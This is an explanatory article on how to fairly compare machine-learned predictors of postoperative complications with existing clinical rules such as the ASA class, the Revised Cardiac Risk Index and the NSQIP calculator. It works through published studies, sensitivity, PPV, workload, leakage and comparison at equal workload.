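# Comparing a machine-learned predictor of surgical complications with the clinical rule it would replace

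## How hospitals pick out high-risk surgical patients now, and what a predictor would change

Preoperative risk assessment estimates how likely a patient is to have a complication after an operation. Hospitals use the estimate to decide who gets extra care, since they don't have enough intensive care beds or clinic time to give it to everyone. Today they rely on an existing rule, which may be a published score, a local checklist or the surgeon's own judgment. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built predictors to replace these rules. A predictor is a machine-learned model that estimates the probability of a complication from a patient's health record. With either method, the hospital flags some patients as high-risk and changes their care.

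### What counts as a complication, and what a flag sets off

*Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, Demartines and Clavien, 2004) gives a widely used definition of a complication as any deviation from the normal postoperative course. This includes events a patient may never notice, such as a brief irregular heartbeat, but not the unavoidable after-effects of an operation or the failure of a smooth operation to cure. The paper also grades complications by the treatment they need. Grade I needs almost nothing (a drug for nausea, say), grade II needs other drugs or a transfusion, and grade III needs a further procedure. Grade IV is life-threatening and needs intensive care, and grade V is death. Some studies, such as *Determining Surgical Complications in the Overweight (DISCOVER)*, count only grades III to V, which they call "major" complications.

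Roughly one surgical inpatient in six has a complication. *Surgical outcomes research in LMICs*, a review centred on low- and middle-income countries, reports a week-long count in 474 hospitals across 27 countries, in which 16.8% of 44,814 elective patients had a complication in hospital and 0.5% died there. The rate varies widely by operation. *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*, by Cohen, Liu and colleagues, tabulates records from 2016 to 2020 in which complications followed 3% of thyroid removals, 4% of knee replacements, 18% of bowel resections and 35% of open repairs of an aortic aneurysm.

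The complication rate also depends on which events count as complications. Bleeding, superficial wound infection and irregular heartbeat were the most common complications in the international count. Of these, only superficial wound infection is among the 17 events that make up "any complication" in the American College of Surgeons' *About the ACS Risk Calculator*, although bleeding that sends a patient back to the operating room would be counted as a return to the operating room. A predictor is trained to predict a particular list of complications, so a hospital that cares about a different list should not expect the same performance.

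Even an accurate flag can prevent complications only if the hospital acts on it, and hospitals respond in different ways. They may refer the patient to a preoperative clinic, where staff review medicines and treat problems such as anaemia, or to prehabilitation, which means exercise and better nutrition in the weeks before surgery. A geriatrician may share the care of an older patient. On the day of surgery, the team may measure blood pressure through a line in an artery, and may book a bed in intensive care for afterwards. Intensive care beds are the scarcest of these resources. Even in the high-income countries in the international count, hospitals planned a critical care admission for only 11.4% of patients.

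### The existing rules

The most familiar rule is the American Society of Anesthesiologists' (ASA) physical status classification. A doctor examines the patient, reviews their history and picks one of six classes, from I (healthy) to VI (a brain-dead organ donor), adding an "E" for an emergency. Its designers in 1940 and 1941 meant it to describe patients, not to predict their outcomes, according to *The Relationship Between the American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026). Hospitals use it for prediction anyway, usually by treating class III or above as high risk. At the Portuguese hospital in *Elective surgery during a global health crisis*, that threshold would have flagged about 30% of patients.

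How many patients the cut-off flags also depends on who does the scoring. In *Mind the gap* (El youzouri, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), surgeons and anaesthesiologists at a German university hospital rated the same 684 patients without seeing each other's answers. A cut-off of class III or above would have flagged 213 patients (31%) using the surgeons' ratings and 364 (53%) using the anaesthesiologists'. A panel of senior doctors working from the records put 43% in those classes. The gap between surgeons and anaesthesiologists may partly reflect inexperience, because residents made nine in ten of the surgeons' ratings and surgeons there do not normally assign the class.

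The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, from 1999, gives a patient one point for each of six factors: a high-risk operation, ischaemic heart disease, heart failure, a past stroke or similar event, diabetes treated with insulin, and a creatinine level above 2 mg/dL (a sign of poor kidney function). *Tools and scores for general and cardiovascular perioperative risk assessment* reports the risk of a major cardiac complication as 0.4% with no points, 0.9% with one, 7% with two and 11% with three or more. The jump at two points makes that a natural cut-off. The index covers only the heart and was never meant to predict other complications, such as pneumonia or wound infection.

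The American College of Surgeons runs a much broader calculator through its National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP). A clinician enters the planned procedure and 20 facts about the patient, including age, ASA class, body mass index, smoking, diabetes and whether the patient depends on others for daily tasks. The calculator estimates risks for 19 outcomes, nearly all as the percentage chance of the outcome within 30 days. Surgeons who know of something the form misses can raise the risks by one or two standard deviations, according to the College's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*. The form leaves out laboratory results because the surgeon may not have them yet when discussing the operation with the patient. The calculator has no built-in cut-off, so a hospital that wants to use it to flag patients must choose a percentage.

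The American College of Surgeons' NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator has moved from logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and turns the sum into a probability, to a machine-learning method trained on about four million operations (Cohen and colleagues, 2023). Fukuyo, Tokunaga and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method Best Predicts Postoperative Complications*, describe the resulting improvement as limited. The calculator now differs from the newer predictors mainly because someone has to type in each patient's data. Its terms of use, in *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, forbid anyone to automate it or build it into a health record.

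P-POSSUM and SORT serve a similar purpose, and both use logistic regression. P-POSSUM, the Portsmouth version of a British score, estimates the risk of complications and death from the patient's physiology and the severity of the operation. SORT, the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, uses the ASA class as one of its inputs, as the NSQIP calculator does, so disagreement between doctors over the class affects the estimates from both SORT and the NSQIP calculator. Like the NSQIP calculator, P-POSSUM and SORT produce a probability, and the hospital has to decide what probability counts as high risk.

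Local checklists vary because each hospital writes its own. One hospital might refer every patient over 75 who takes a blood thinner or has lost weight, without calculating a score. Staff can get a yes-or-no answer in a minute. But the hospital can't change how many patients the list flags without rewriting it, which it would have to do if the list flagged 35% of patients and the clinic had room for only 20%.

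Hospitals also rely on the surgeon's own judgement, which isn't recorded as a score unless somebody asks for one. Researchers in Boston collected 216 preoperative assessments from surgeons and found that intuition predicted complications in its own right, though less well than the NSQIP calculator did, according to OR Manager's *Prognostic value of preop surgeon intuition vs ACS-NSQIP risk calculator* (2023). A predictor that beats the ASA class may therefore still add little in a hospital where experienced surgeons already decide who needs the clinic.

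### What a predictor takes in and puts out

MySurgeryRisk, from the University of Florida, is an example of the newer kind of predictor. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that automatically draws 99 items from the electronic health record before surgery. They cover demographic details, insurance, diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results, the procedure code and the clinician's specialty. The software replaces a missing number with the median from the patients used to build the model, and treats a missing category as a separate category.

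The model is a large set of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. A further step improves calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, so that closer to 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The model gives each patient four probabilities, for admission to intensive care, mechanical ventilation, acute kidney injury and death in hospital. To turn these probabilities into flags, the researchers set a threshold for each outcome where the sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest. The threshold was 9% for intensive care and 1% for death.

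A hospital that replaces its checklist with such a tool gets a risk score for every patient on the surgical list without taking up staff time, and it can choose the score above which a patient counts as high-risk. It also comes to depend on what the patient's record contains. Ren and colleagues found that their models did worse for patients transferred from other hospitals, and they suspect that details of the earlier care are lost in the transfer.

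### Reading the two-by-two table

Any rule, old or new, that flags patients sorts them into four groups, according to whether it flags them and whether they have a complication. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have a complication, and that a rule flags 24 of the 100, including 6 of those 10.

| | Complication | No complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
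| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a complication whom the rule flagged (6 of 10, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without a complication whom it did not flag (72 of 90, or 80%). Both figures come from reading down a column, while the positive predictive value (PPV) comes from reading across the top row. PPV is the share of flagged patients who go on to have a complication (6 of 24, or 25%). Workload is the share of all patients whom the rule flags (here 24%), and is the figure the clinic manager will want first.

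These quantities are tied together. Anyone who knows the complication rate, the sensitivity and the specificity can work out the other two:

workload = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24

PPV = sensitivity × rate ÷ workload = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 0.25

The formula is useful because papers often leave out workload. Ren and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 82% for intensive care admission, which followed 9.9% of the operations they tested on. From these figures, the formula shows that the tool flags about 25% of cases with a PPV of 35%, which matches the PPV they report.

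A predictor that gives probabilities has a different two-by-two table for every threshold, so researchers usually summarize its performance with a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). In a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who had a complication and one who did not, the AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the higher risk to the patient who had the complication. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. In the example there are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 would rank 720 of them correctly.

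Fukuyo and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.84 for P-POSSUM. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, 2026) summarises a study of 150 emergency patients in which the POTTER calculator reached 0.88 for death, compared with 0.84 for the surgeons, and 0.83 for bleeding, compared with 0.74. Cohen and colleagues tested the NSQIP calculator separately within six groups of operations and got an average AUROC of only 0.70 across outcomes. They point out that AUROC tends to fall as the group narrows, because patients having the same operation resemble one another and are harder to rank by risk. AUROCs from different sets of patients are therefore a poor basis for choosing between tools.

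A model can also have a high AUROC and a very low PPV. Of the four MySurgeryRisk models, the one for death in hospital has the highest AUROC (0.95) and the lowest PPV (4%). Only about 8 in every 1,000 patients died, and at the chosen threshold the model flags 7 of those 8, along with nearly 160 patients who survive. That many false flags may be acceptable if a flag triggers a phone call, but much less so if it triggers an intensive care bed. Net benefit accounts for this trade-off by counting true flags and subtracting false ones at a weight set by the threshold.

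### From retrospective models to tools in use

Research in this field has mostly stopped at building models. Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 machine-learning studies published up to August 2023 in *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*. Only 13% had undergone external validation, meaning a test of the finished model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. The reviewers rated about 90% at high or unclear risk of bias, often because the papers reported performance poorly, had too few complications for the number of inputs, or did not explain clearly how they had guarded against overfitting (a model learning the quirks of its own data). Only one study resembled a randomised trial, and it had 68 patients.

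Mevik's review covers the next stage, tools that have been tried on real patients or with practising surgeons. The search, which ran to January 2025, found 19 studies, eight of them randomised trials. Eleven of the 19 concern a single product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists during an operation that blood pressure is about to drop. Its manufacturer helped to fund seven of those 11. The index does not identify high-risk patients before surgery, so it cannot help decide who should go to a preoperative clinic. One of the remaining eight studies concerns the original NSQIP calculator, which Mevik counts as AI even though it used logistic regression at the time. Mevik found few of the tools in routine use and no consistent evidence that they improve surgical outcomes.

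The 2026 MySurgeryRisk study covered 508,097 hospital stays with major surgery at 14 institutions in the OneFlorida network, making it far larger than most earlier studies. Ren and colleagues built the models on the earliest 70% of cases, used the next 10% for calibration and tested on the latest 20%. AUROCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. Testing on later patients is stricter than testing on a random sample, particularly because the pandemic changed who was having surgery in the meantime. However, the test cases came from the same network as the training data. Ren and colleagues call the predictions "highly generalizable" but list the lack of external validation among the study's limitations.

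Admission to intensive care is an imperfect measure of complications, because hospitals routinely send patients there after certain operations. Surgeons already know which operations these are, but a model can achieve a good AUROC for intensive care by learning them. The procedure code was the strongest input for all four outcomes.

Ren and colleagues also did not run an existing rule on the same patients, so their results do not show what a hospital would gain by switching. Other researchers have made this kind of comparison. At UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's health system, a predictor tested on the records of 1.25 million surgical patients reached an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.897 for the NSQIP calculator, MedTech Dive reported in 2023. The difference in AUROC does not show how many more complications the new predictor's flags would catch.

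There is little evidence on how surgeons use predictions, and the results are mixed. An early pilot of MySurgeryRisk found that surgeons sorted patients by risk more accurately after seeing its output, but a later study with 67 surgeons and 100 cases found no significant change in their accuracy. Clinicians told the Florida team that they used the NSQIP calculator most, even though they had to type in the data, because they found it credible and knew that many hospitals had tested it.

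## Setting up a fair comparison

The gap between a predictor's AUROC and an existing rule's depends partly on choices such as which patients to include and how to score the rule. A hospital planning its own comparison should write these choices down before anyone sees a result. Staff who pick the outcome or the cut-off afterwards can unintentionally choose one that favours the tool they prefer.

Six decisions need a written answer. The table gives an example for a hospital that is thinking of replacing its checklist with a predictor.

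| Decision | Example of a written answer |
|---|---|
| Action | Staff offer flagged patients an appointment at the preoperative clinic, which has room for 20% of patients |
| Eligible patients | Every adult booked for a planned operation with an overnight stay, including those with missing test results |
| Moment of prediction | 8 a.m. on the day after booking |
| Outcome | A complication of grade III or above within 30 days of the operation, at any hospital |
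| Comparators | The checklist with surgeons' overrides; the checklist with a movable cut-off; a plain regression on the checklist's items |
| Main measure | Sensitivity when each tool flags 20% of patients |

The hospital should first decide what action the prediction will guide, because that decision limits the other answers. A clinic needs weeks to treat anaemia, so it can't use a score that arrives the day before surgery, however accurate. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* points out that an estimate made before surgery can guide prevention, while an update made afterwards can guide monitoring and scans. Researchers who have no action in mind tend to report an AUROC without addressing how many patients a hospital has the capacity to flag.

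### Patients and missing data

The comparison should include every patient the hospital would have to make a decision about. Some existing rules don't cover them all. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' risk model, a widely used score in heart surgery, applies to fewer than 80% of heart operations, according to *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Adverse Events* (Jin, Amal and colleagues, 2025). When a rule leaves patients out, researchers should compare the tools on the patients both can score and report the predictor's results on the others separately, since covering those patients may be the predictor's main benefit.

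Researchers also lose patients by dropping anyone with missing data. Test results are rarely missing at random, because a doctor may have seen no reason to test a healthy patient or had no time to test a very sick one. In the UPMC predictor, a missing magnesium result lowered the predicted risk (Mahajan, Esper and colleagues, 2023, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients*). Dropping patients without that result would have removed a low-risk group that the live tool has to score. A reader can spot this mistake by checking whether the study analysed far fewer patients than the hospital operated on, and whether the two groups had different complication rates.

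Entry requirements can have a similar effect. The UPMC researchers included only patients who had already seen a doctor at a UPMC office. Their results therefore provide little evidence about patients new to the system, whose records contain the least information.

### Inputs recorded too late

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not yet exist when it makes its prediction, which makes it look better on old records than it can be in use. At UPMC the software scores each patient at 8 a.m. on the day after booking, so it cannot use a blood test taken a week later. Mahajan and colleagues used the code of the scheduled operation and left out unexpected procedures that surgeons added during it. They fault the Duke University model for needing data from the operation itself. Corey, Kashyap and colleagues (2018) describe that model in *Development and validation of machine learning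 models to identify high-risk surgical patients*.

Diagnosis codes are a common source of leakage, because staff assign them at the end of a hospital stay. Harris, Pimpalkar and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Risk Prediction for Non-cardiac Surgery Using the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram*, when they built a predictor at Johns Hopkins University from about 37,000 admissions to a Boston hospital. The predictor combines an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, with the patient's age, sex, type of admission and diagnoses. The main outcome it predicts is a heart attack or stroke in hospital, or death within 30 days.

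The Boston records gave only the date of each operation, so the researchers used only ECGs from at least a day before it. They also removed four diagnoses that surgery could have caused, including heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms. But they kept paralysis, which strokes often cause, and fluid and electrolyte disorders, which are common after surgery. If some patients received those diagnoses because of events after the operation, the model's inputs included information about the outcome it was supposed to predict.

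Leakage often shows up as one input that predicts complications suspiciously well, or as a drop in performance once the tool runs on live data. Researchers can test for it by rebuilding each patient's record using only entries time-stamped before the prediction. The protocol should also set a maximum age for inputs. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced ECG score for perioperative risk assessment in non-cardiac surgery* (2026), for example, used only ECGs from the 30 days before surgery.

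An existing rule can benefit from leakage too. Anaesthetists often assign the ASA class on the day of surgery, which is too late for a referral made at booking. Using that class in the comparison gives the rule information that the clinic would not have had at booking.

### The outcome and how researchers count it

Many studies take their outcomes from diagnosis codes, which American hospitals record largely for billing. The UPMC researchers did this for heart attacks, heart failure and strokes, and the Johns Hopkins researchers for heart attacks and strokes. Coders can miss a complication that is poorly described in the notes, and a code doesn't always show whether a condition began before the operation. In the American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician’s Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023), Clifford Ko, a director at the College, calls NSQIP data "demonstrably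 superior to claims, billing, and administrative data" for predicting outcomes, though he isn't neutral, since the College runs NSQIP. Harris and colleagues accept that coding errors could have affected their results, but point out that their model did about as well at predicting death in hospital, which is hard to miscode.

A predictor trained on codes has a further advantage over a rule when researchers test both on codes, because it can learn which patients tend to receive those codes. A hospital can measure the problem by having reviewers read a random sample of notes, without seeing either tool's output, and comparing the complication rate they find with the coded rate.

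The time window also matters, because many complications appear after the patient goes home. Mahajan and colleagues warn that the true rates of death and heart complications may be higher than they reported, since some patients get their later care outside UPMC. Harris and colleagues used state death records to find deaths within 30 days, but counted heart attacks and strokes only if they happened in hospital.

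Researchers can also put an existing rule at a disadvantage by judging it on an outcome it was not designed to predict. The Johns Hopkins team compared their predictor with the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, which predicts only heart complications. On the combined outcome, which includes strokes and deaths from any cause, the predictor's AUROC was 0.835 and the index's was 0.668, a gap of 0.167. For heart attacks alone, which are closer to the index's purpose, the gap was 0.092 (0.858 against 0.766).

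The heart-attack gap narrowed further, to 0.038, when the researchers trained the model on admissions up to 2016 and tested it on admissions from 2017 to 2019. That test included fewer than 90 heart attacks, so the estimate is rough. Still, a hospital that wanted to predict heart attacks would expect a much smaller improvement from switching to the model than the result for the combined outcome suggests.

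### Testing the existing rule as used, and at its best

A comparison should include the existing rule both as printed and as staff use it, with their overrides. Suppose a checklist flags 35 of 100 patients, and surgeons then take 10 off the list and add 5 others. The clinic sees 30 patients, and the predictor would replace the process that chose those 30. If researchers test only the printed checklist, they leave out what the surgeons' knowledge adds and any mistakes they make.

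Researchers often can't reproduce a rule faithfully from old records. Harris and colleagues looked for past heart disease, heart failure and stroke only in codes from earlier hospital stays. A patient with no earlier stay at that hospital scored zero on all three, even if a doctor would have learned of a past stroke by asking. They also counted diabetic patients as treated with insulin if they had an order for it in hospital. Doctors often give insulin for a few days to patients who don't take it at home, so some patients probably got a point they shouldn't have. An index scored this way may perform worse than one scored at the bedside.

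The other version is the rule at its best, which can show the hospital whether a simple fix would work as well as a new system. For a score that gives probabilities, the first fix is recalibration. *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients* reports that, without recalibration, the calculator predicted a complication rate of 13.7% among 242 older patients who had lower-back surgery, when the actual rate was 43.8%. It also predicted an average stay of 5.7 days, when the actual average was 19.9, which suggests that these patients' care differed greatly from care in the American hospitals whose data were used to build the calculator.

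A simple recalibration multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Here the factor would be about five, so a predicted risk of 10% would become about 35%. The order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but many more patients would exceed any cut-off. Comparing a predictor with the uncorrected calculator at a fixed cut-off would make the calculator look much less sensitive than it would be after recalibration.

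The second fix is to make the checklist's cut-off adjustable. A hospital can count how many items each patient meets and flag those with two or more instead of one or more. Otherwise, researchers can adjust only the predictor to flag as many patients as the clinic can handle.

The UPMC researchers developed their model on 1.25 million patients but compared it with the NSQIP calculator on only 902. They picked the 902 at random from one hospital's operations between April and June 2021, and kept the number small because three of them had to type each patient's details into the calculator. They compared the tools only on predicting deaths. The model's AUROC was 0.945, against 0.897 for the calculator. The difference of 0.048 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.091, so the true advantage could be negligible or nearly twice as large.

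Mahajan and colleagues also report that the predictor had a specificity of 87% against the calculator's 68%, and a PPV of 15% against 8%. Those rounded figures imply that the calculator flagged about 300 of the 902 patients, of whom roughly 24 died, and the predictor flagged about 130, of whom roughly 20 died. At the cut-off used, the calculator therefore seems to have caught slightly more deaths but raised many more false alarms. A stricter cut-off would have raised its specificity, so part of the reported difference comes from the researchers' choice of cut-off.

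### A plain regression on the rule's own inputs

A new predictor usually differs from the existing rule in several ways at once, because its builders fit it to local patients, give it more data and use a more flexible algorithm. The UPMC predictor had all these advantages over a calculator built on data from hundreds of other hospitals, so the comparison cannot show which advantage produced the gain.

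A plain logistic regression can help separate the gains from local fitting, additional inputs and the machine-learning algorithm. Researchers first fit the regression to local patients using only the rule's inputs. If this closes most of the gap between the rule and the machine-learned predictor, the hospital needs new weights for its old rule rather than a new system. Researchers then add the predictor's additional inputs to the regression to measure how much they contribute. Finally, they give the same inputs to the machine-learning algorithm, and any further improvement comes from the algorithm.

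Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022) took the last of these steps for an earlier version of MySurgeryRisk in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*. They gave the same 135 inputs to a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and to a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and is much closer to ordinary regression. In 22,300 later operations, the two models' AUROCs differed by at most 0.02 on any of ten outcomes. The choice of inputs sometimes mattered more. For wound complications, the random forest's AUROC was 0.78 with either 55 or 135 inputs, but 0.71 with a different set of 101.

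The Johns Hopkins results also suggest that much of the gain came from ordinary clinical data. A model that used only a list of other illnesses, with no ECG, had an AUROC of 0.773 on the combined outcome. That is 0.105 above the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, compared with 0.167 for the full predictor. The remaining 0.062 can't all be due to the ECG, because the full predictor also used age, sex and whether the admission was an emergency. Measuring the ECG's contribution would require a model with every clinical input and no ECG, which the 2024 results don't include. Leakage through the illness codes may also have inflated both models' scores.

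### When the existing rule is a surgeon's judgement

When surgeons decide without a score, researchers have to ask them for estimates, and how they ask can affect the result. In *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition*, Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2023) collected 216 assessments in Boston by text message just before each operation. Surgeons rated each patient's risk as lower than average, average or higher than average. A model based on those ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a regression on NSQIP data from 9,182 general surgery patients at the same hospital. Combining the surgeons' ratings with some of the clinical data also gave 0.83.

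The two main figures come from different sets of patients, so the gap of 0.13 may partly reflect how easy each set was to rank. The three-way question also lowered the surgeons' AUROC, because two patients with the same answer count as a half-right pair and most patients fell into just two of the three groups. Surgeons might do better if they could give a percentage. The American College of Surgeons notes that most of the surgeons worked in trauma and emergency surgery, so their judgement may not resemble that of a surgeon who has known a patient for months before a planned operation.

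MySurgeryRisk's developers tested the model and surgeons on the same patients. Ren and colleagues in 2022 compared surgeons' first estimates with the model's predictions for eight complications in 100 cases (97 for kidney injury). The model had the higher AUROC for four complications and the surgeons for the other four. Only the difference for blood clots in the veins was statistically significant, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the model and 0.60 for the surgeons. With eight separate tests, though, the chance of at least one such result by luck alone is about one in three.

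One hundred cases are too few to establish Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the model matched the surgeons' accuracy. Clots followed 5.6% of operations in the larger group, and at that rate about six patients in the sample would have had one. The model's AUROC for cardiovascular complications was 0.81 in the 22,300 operations but 0.49, no better than chance, in the 100 cases. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups of patients, although the surgeons and the model judged the same people. A paired test would have been better at detecting a real difference.

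Surgeons should give their estimates at the same time as the predictor and before seeing any score. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* warns that scores such as P-POSSUM may have influenced the estimates in some earlier studies. Several surgeons should take part, since one may not be typical. In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery*, two of three surgeons had a slightly lower AUROC than a published model, and the third had a slightly higher one.

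Researchers must also check both the model and the rule against what happened to the patients. In *Risk assessment in aortic aneurysm repair by medical specialists*, specialists estimated risks for five written cases, and the researchers treated the NSQIP calculator's output as the right answer. This design can measure how closely doctors agree with the calculator, but not which is more accurate.

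### The main measure

Press coverage of the Johns Hopkins predictor shows the need to name one measure in advance. Technology Networks' *AI Predicts Complications From Surgery Better Than Doctors* reports that the model predicted complications with "85% accuracy", while existing risk scores are accurate in about 60% of cases. Despite the headline, the researchers compared the model with a risk score, and no doctors made predictions.

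Accuracy normally means the share of all patients a tool classifies correctly. For the combined outcome, which 6.6% of patients had, the predictor's sensitivity was 85.5% and its specificity was 64.5%. Its accuracy was therefore about 66%, so the 85% reported in the press is most likely its sensitivity. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index was more accurate, at about 72%. A tool that classified every patient as low-risk would be 93% accurate, so accuracy is a poor main measure when complications are uncommon.

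Sensitivity alone is not a fair measure either. Harris and colleagues used thresholds of 5% predicted risk for the predictor and two points for the index. By the workload formula, the predictor flagged about 39% of patients and the index about 28%. Part of the predictor's higher sensitivity (86% against 52%) therefore came from flagging more people. A hospital whose clinic has room for 20% of patients should compare the tools when each flags 20%, and can also report AUROC.

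### Published guidance

Two sets of guidelines address much of what a fair comparison requires. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Its items include who was eligible, how and when the researchers measured each input, the outcome and its time window, how they handled missing data, and which measures they used to compare models. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results. Its questions cover four areas: patients and data sources, inputs, outcome, and analysis. Researchers still have to choose which existing rule to compare the model with.

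A fully reported comparison can still be unfair. The UPMC and 2022 MySurgeryRisk researchers both followed the original TRIPOD reporting guideline, and their comparisons still had the weaknesses described above. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models* (Tsokkou, Konstantinididis and colleagues, 2026) applied PROBAST-based criteria to 13 studies of machine learning in colorectal surgery, and none met all of them. A hospital can check its own protocol against the PROBAST+AI questions before collecting data, while it can still change the design.

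## What a gain in sensitivity shows, and what it can hide

The Johns Hopkins predictor had a higher sensitivity than the Revised Cardiac Risk Index partly because it flagged more people. Readers of published comparisons often have to work out for themselves how much of a gain came from flagging more people and how much from ranking them better. This split matters to a hospital whose clinic has a fixed number of appointments.

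### How extra flags raise sensitivity

Suppose a hospital operates on 10,000 patients, and 1,000 of them have a complication. The existing rule flags 2,000 patients in advance, including 500 of those who have a complication. The predictor flags 4,000, including 650 of those who have a complication. Sensitivity rises from 50% to 65%.

Suppose the hospital keeps its rule and also flags 2,000 patients drawn at random from the 8,000 the rule did not flag. Those 8,000 patients include the other 500 complications, so a random quarter of the patients should include about 125.

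| | Flagged | Complications caught | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 2,000 | 500 | 50% | 25% |
| Existing rule plus 2,000 random patients | 4,000 | 625 | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| Predictor | 4,000 | 650 | 65% | 16.3% |

Doubling the number of flags accounts for 12.5 points of the 15-point gain in sensitivity. The predictor is only 2.5 points ahead of the rule when randomly chosen patients are added to the rule's list to match the predictor's number of flags.

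The same sum works for any comparison that reports sensitivity and workload. If the rule has sensitivity s and workload w, and the predictor has a larger workload v, then adding random patients to the rule's list until it reaches v gives

padded sensitivity = s + (1 − s) × (v − w) ÷ (1 − w)

In the Johns Hopkins comparison, the predictor flagged about 39% of patients and had a sensitivity of 86%, while the Revised Cardiac Risk Index flagged about 28% and had a sensitivity of 52%. Adding randomly chosen patients to the index's list until it also covered 39% would raise its sensitivity to about 59%. The predictor's longer list therefore explains at least 7 of the 34 points between them, and probably more, because a hospital that wanted a longer list would lower the index's cut-off rather than add patients at random. Most of the gap remains, so the predictor was better at ranking patients for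 that outcome.

### Comparing at equal workload or equal sensitivity

The remedy is to hold either workload or sensitivity fixed and compare the other. A clinic with a set number of appointments should compare sensitivity at equal workload. A hospital that is satisfied with how many complications its rule catches and wants to free up appointments should compare workload at equal sensitivity. If the rule is a yes-or-no checklist, researchers have to match the predictor's workload to the checklist's.

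Anyone with the patient-level data can do this in minutes by sorting patients by predicted risk, flagging the top 2,000 and counting the complications among them. A reader with only the published figures can't get the exact count, but can often set limits on it. In the invented case, the predictor left 6,000 patients unflagged, and 350 of them (5.8%) had complications. If its ranking is sensible, the patients ranked from 2,001 to 4,000 had at least that complication rate, and so at least 117 of the 650 complications among flagged patients. That leaves at most 533 for the top 2,000. The top 2,000 should also have at least 325, half of the 650, because their complication rate should be no lower than that of the next 2,000.

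If the clinic has room for 2,000 patients, the predictor would catch between 325 and 533 complications, compared with the rule's 500. The published figures are consistent with a gain of at most about 3 percentage points, but also with a large loss. A hospital that bought the predictor for its 65% sensitivity, and then raised the threshold to fit the clinic's capacity, could catch fewer complications than before.

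Points scores need one extra step, because many patients share the same score. If 12% of patients have three or more points and 30% have two or more, no cut-off flags exactly 20%. Researchers can flag everyone with three or more points and enough randomly selected patients with two points to reach 20%, then repeat the selection many times and average the results.

Higher sensitivity can also mislead in favour of the existing rule. Periop Leader (2025) describes a study that compared the NSQIP calculator with language models that predict complications from clinical notes. The language models had higher accuracy and precision (another name for PPV), while the calculator had higher sensitivity. If both tools scored the same patients, the calculator must have flagged more of them, because its sensitivity was higher and its PPV lower. Its higher sensitivity is therefore no evidence that it ranks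 patients better.

OR Manager (2025) reports the same study's main result as up to 39 more high-risk patients identified for every 100 who had a complication. This is a gain in sensitivity of up to 39 percentage points over an older technique for turning words into numbers, not over a rule that hospitals use. Readers would need to know the workload of both techniques to tell how much of the gain came from better ranking.

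### The Duke comparison, rebuilt from its published rates

Corey and colleagues published one of the few comparisons that let a reader recover every count. Their model, part of a data project called Pythia, drew on 99,755 operations at Duke University's hospitals between January 2014 and January 2017. It estimated the risk of any complication within 30 days, with complications defined by diagnosis codes. The researchers trained it on the earlier operations and tested it on the latest 11,500. They chose a lasso model, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, many of them to zero.

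When peer reviewers asked for a check against local practice, the researchers took the 5,734 test patients over 65 and applied the criteria that Duke's experts had written for a geriatric preoperative clinic. The criteria flag a patient who takes more than five medicines, has several other illnesses or a neurological disorder, or has recently lost weight. The model flagged 1,933 patients and the criteria flagged 3,102. The researchers reported a sensitivity of 77.24% and a PPV of 37.92% for the model, compared with 73.45% and 22.47% for the criteria.

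Multiplying the model's flags by its PPV gives the complications it caught (1,933 × 0.3792 = 733), and dividing that by its sensitivity gives all the complications in the group (733 ÷ 0.7724 = 949). The criteria's figures give 697 complications caught and the same total of 949, which suggests these counts are right. The published specificities, 74.92% and 49.74%, also match the counts for cases without complications.

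| | Duke model | Expert criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,933 (34%) | 3,102 (54%) |
| Complications caught | 733 | 697 |
| Complications missed | 216 | 252 |
| False positives | 1,200 | 2,405 |
| No complication, not flagged | 3,585 | 2,380 |

The model caught 36 more complications than the criteria, a gain of 3.8 percentage points in sensitivity, while flagging 1,205 fewer patients who had no complication. The operations took place over four months, so the clinic would have had about 290 fewer referrals a month.

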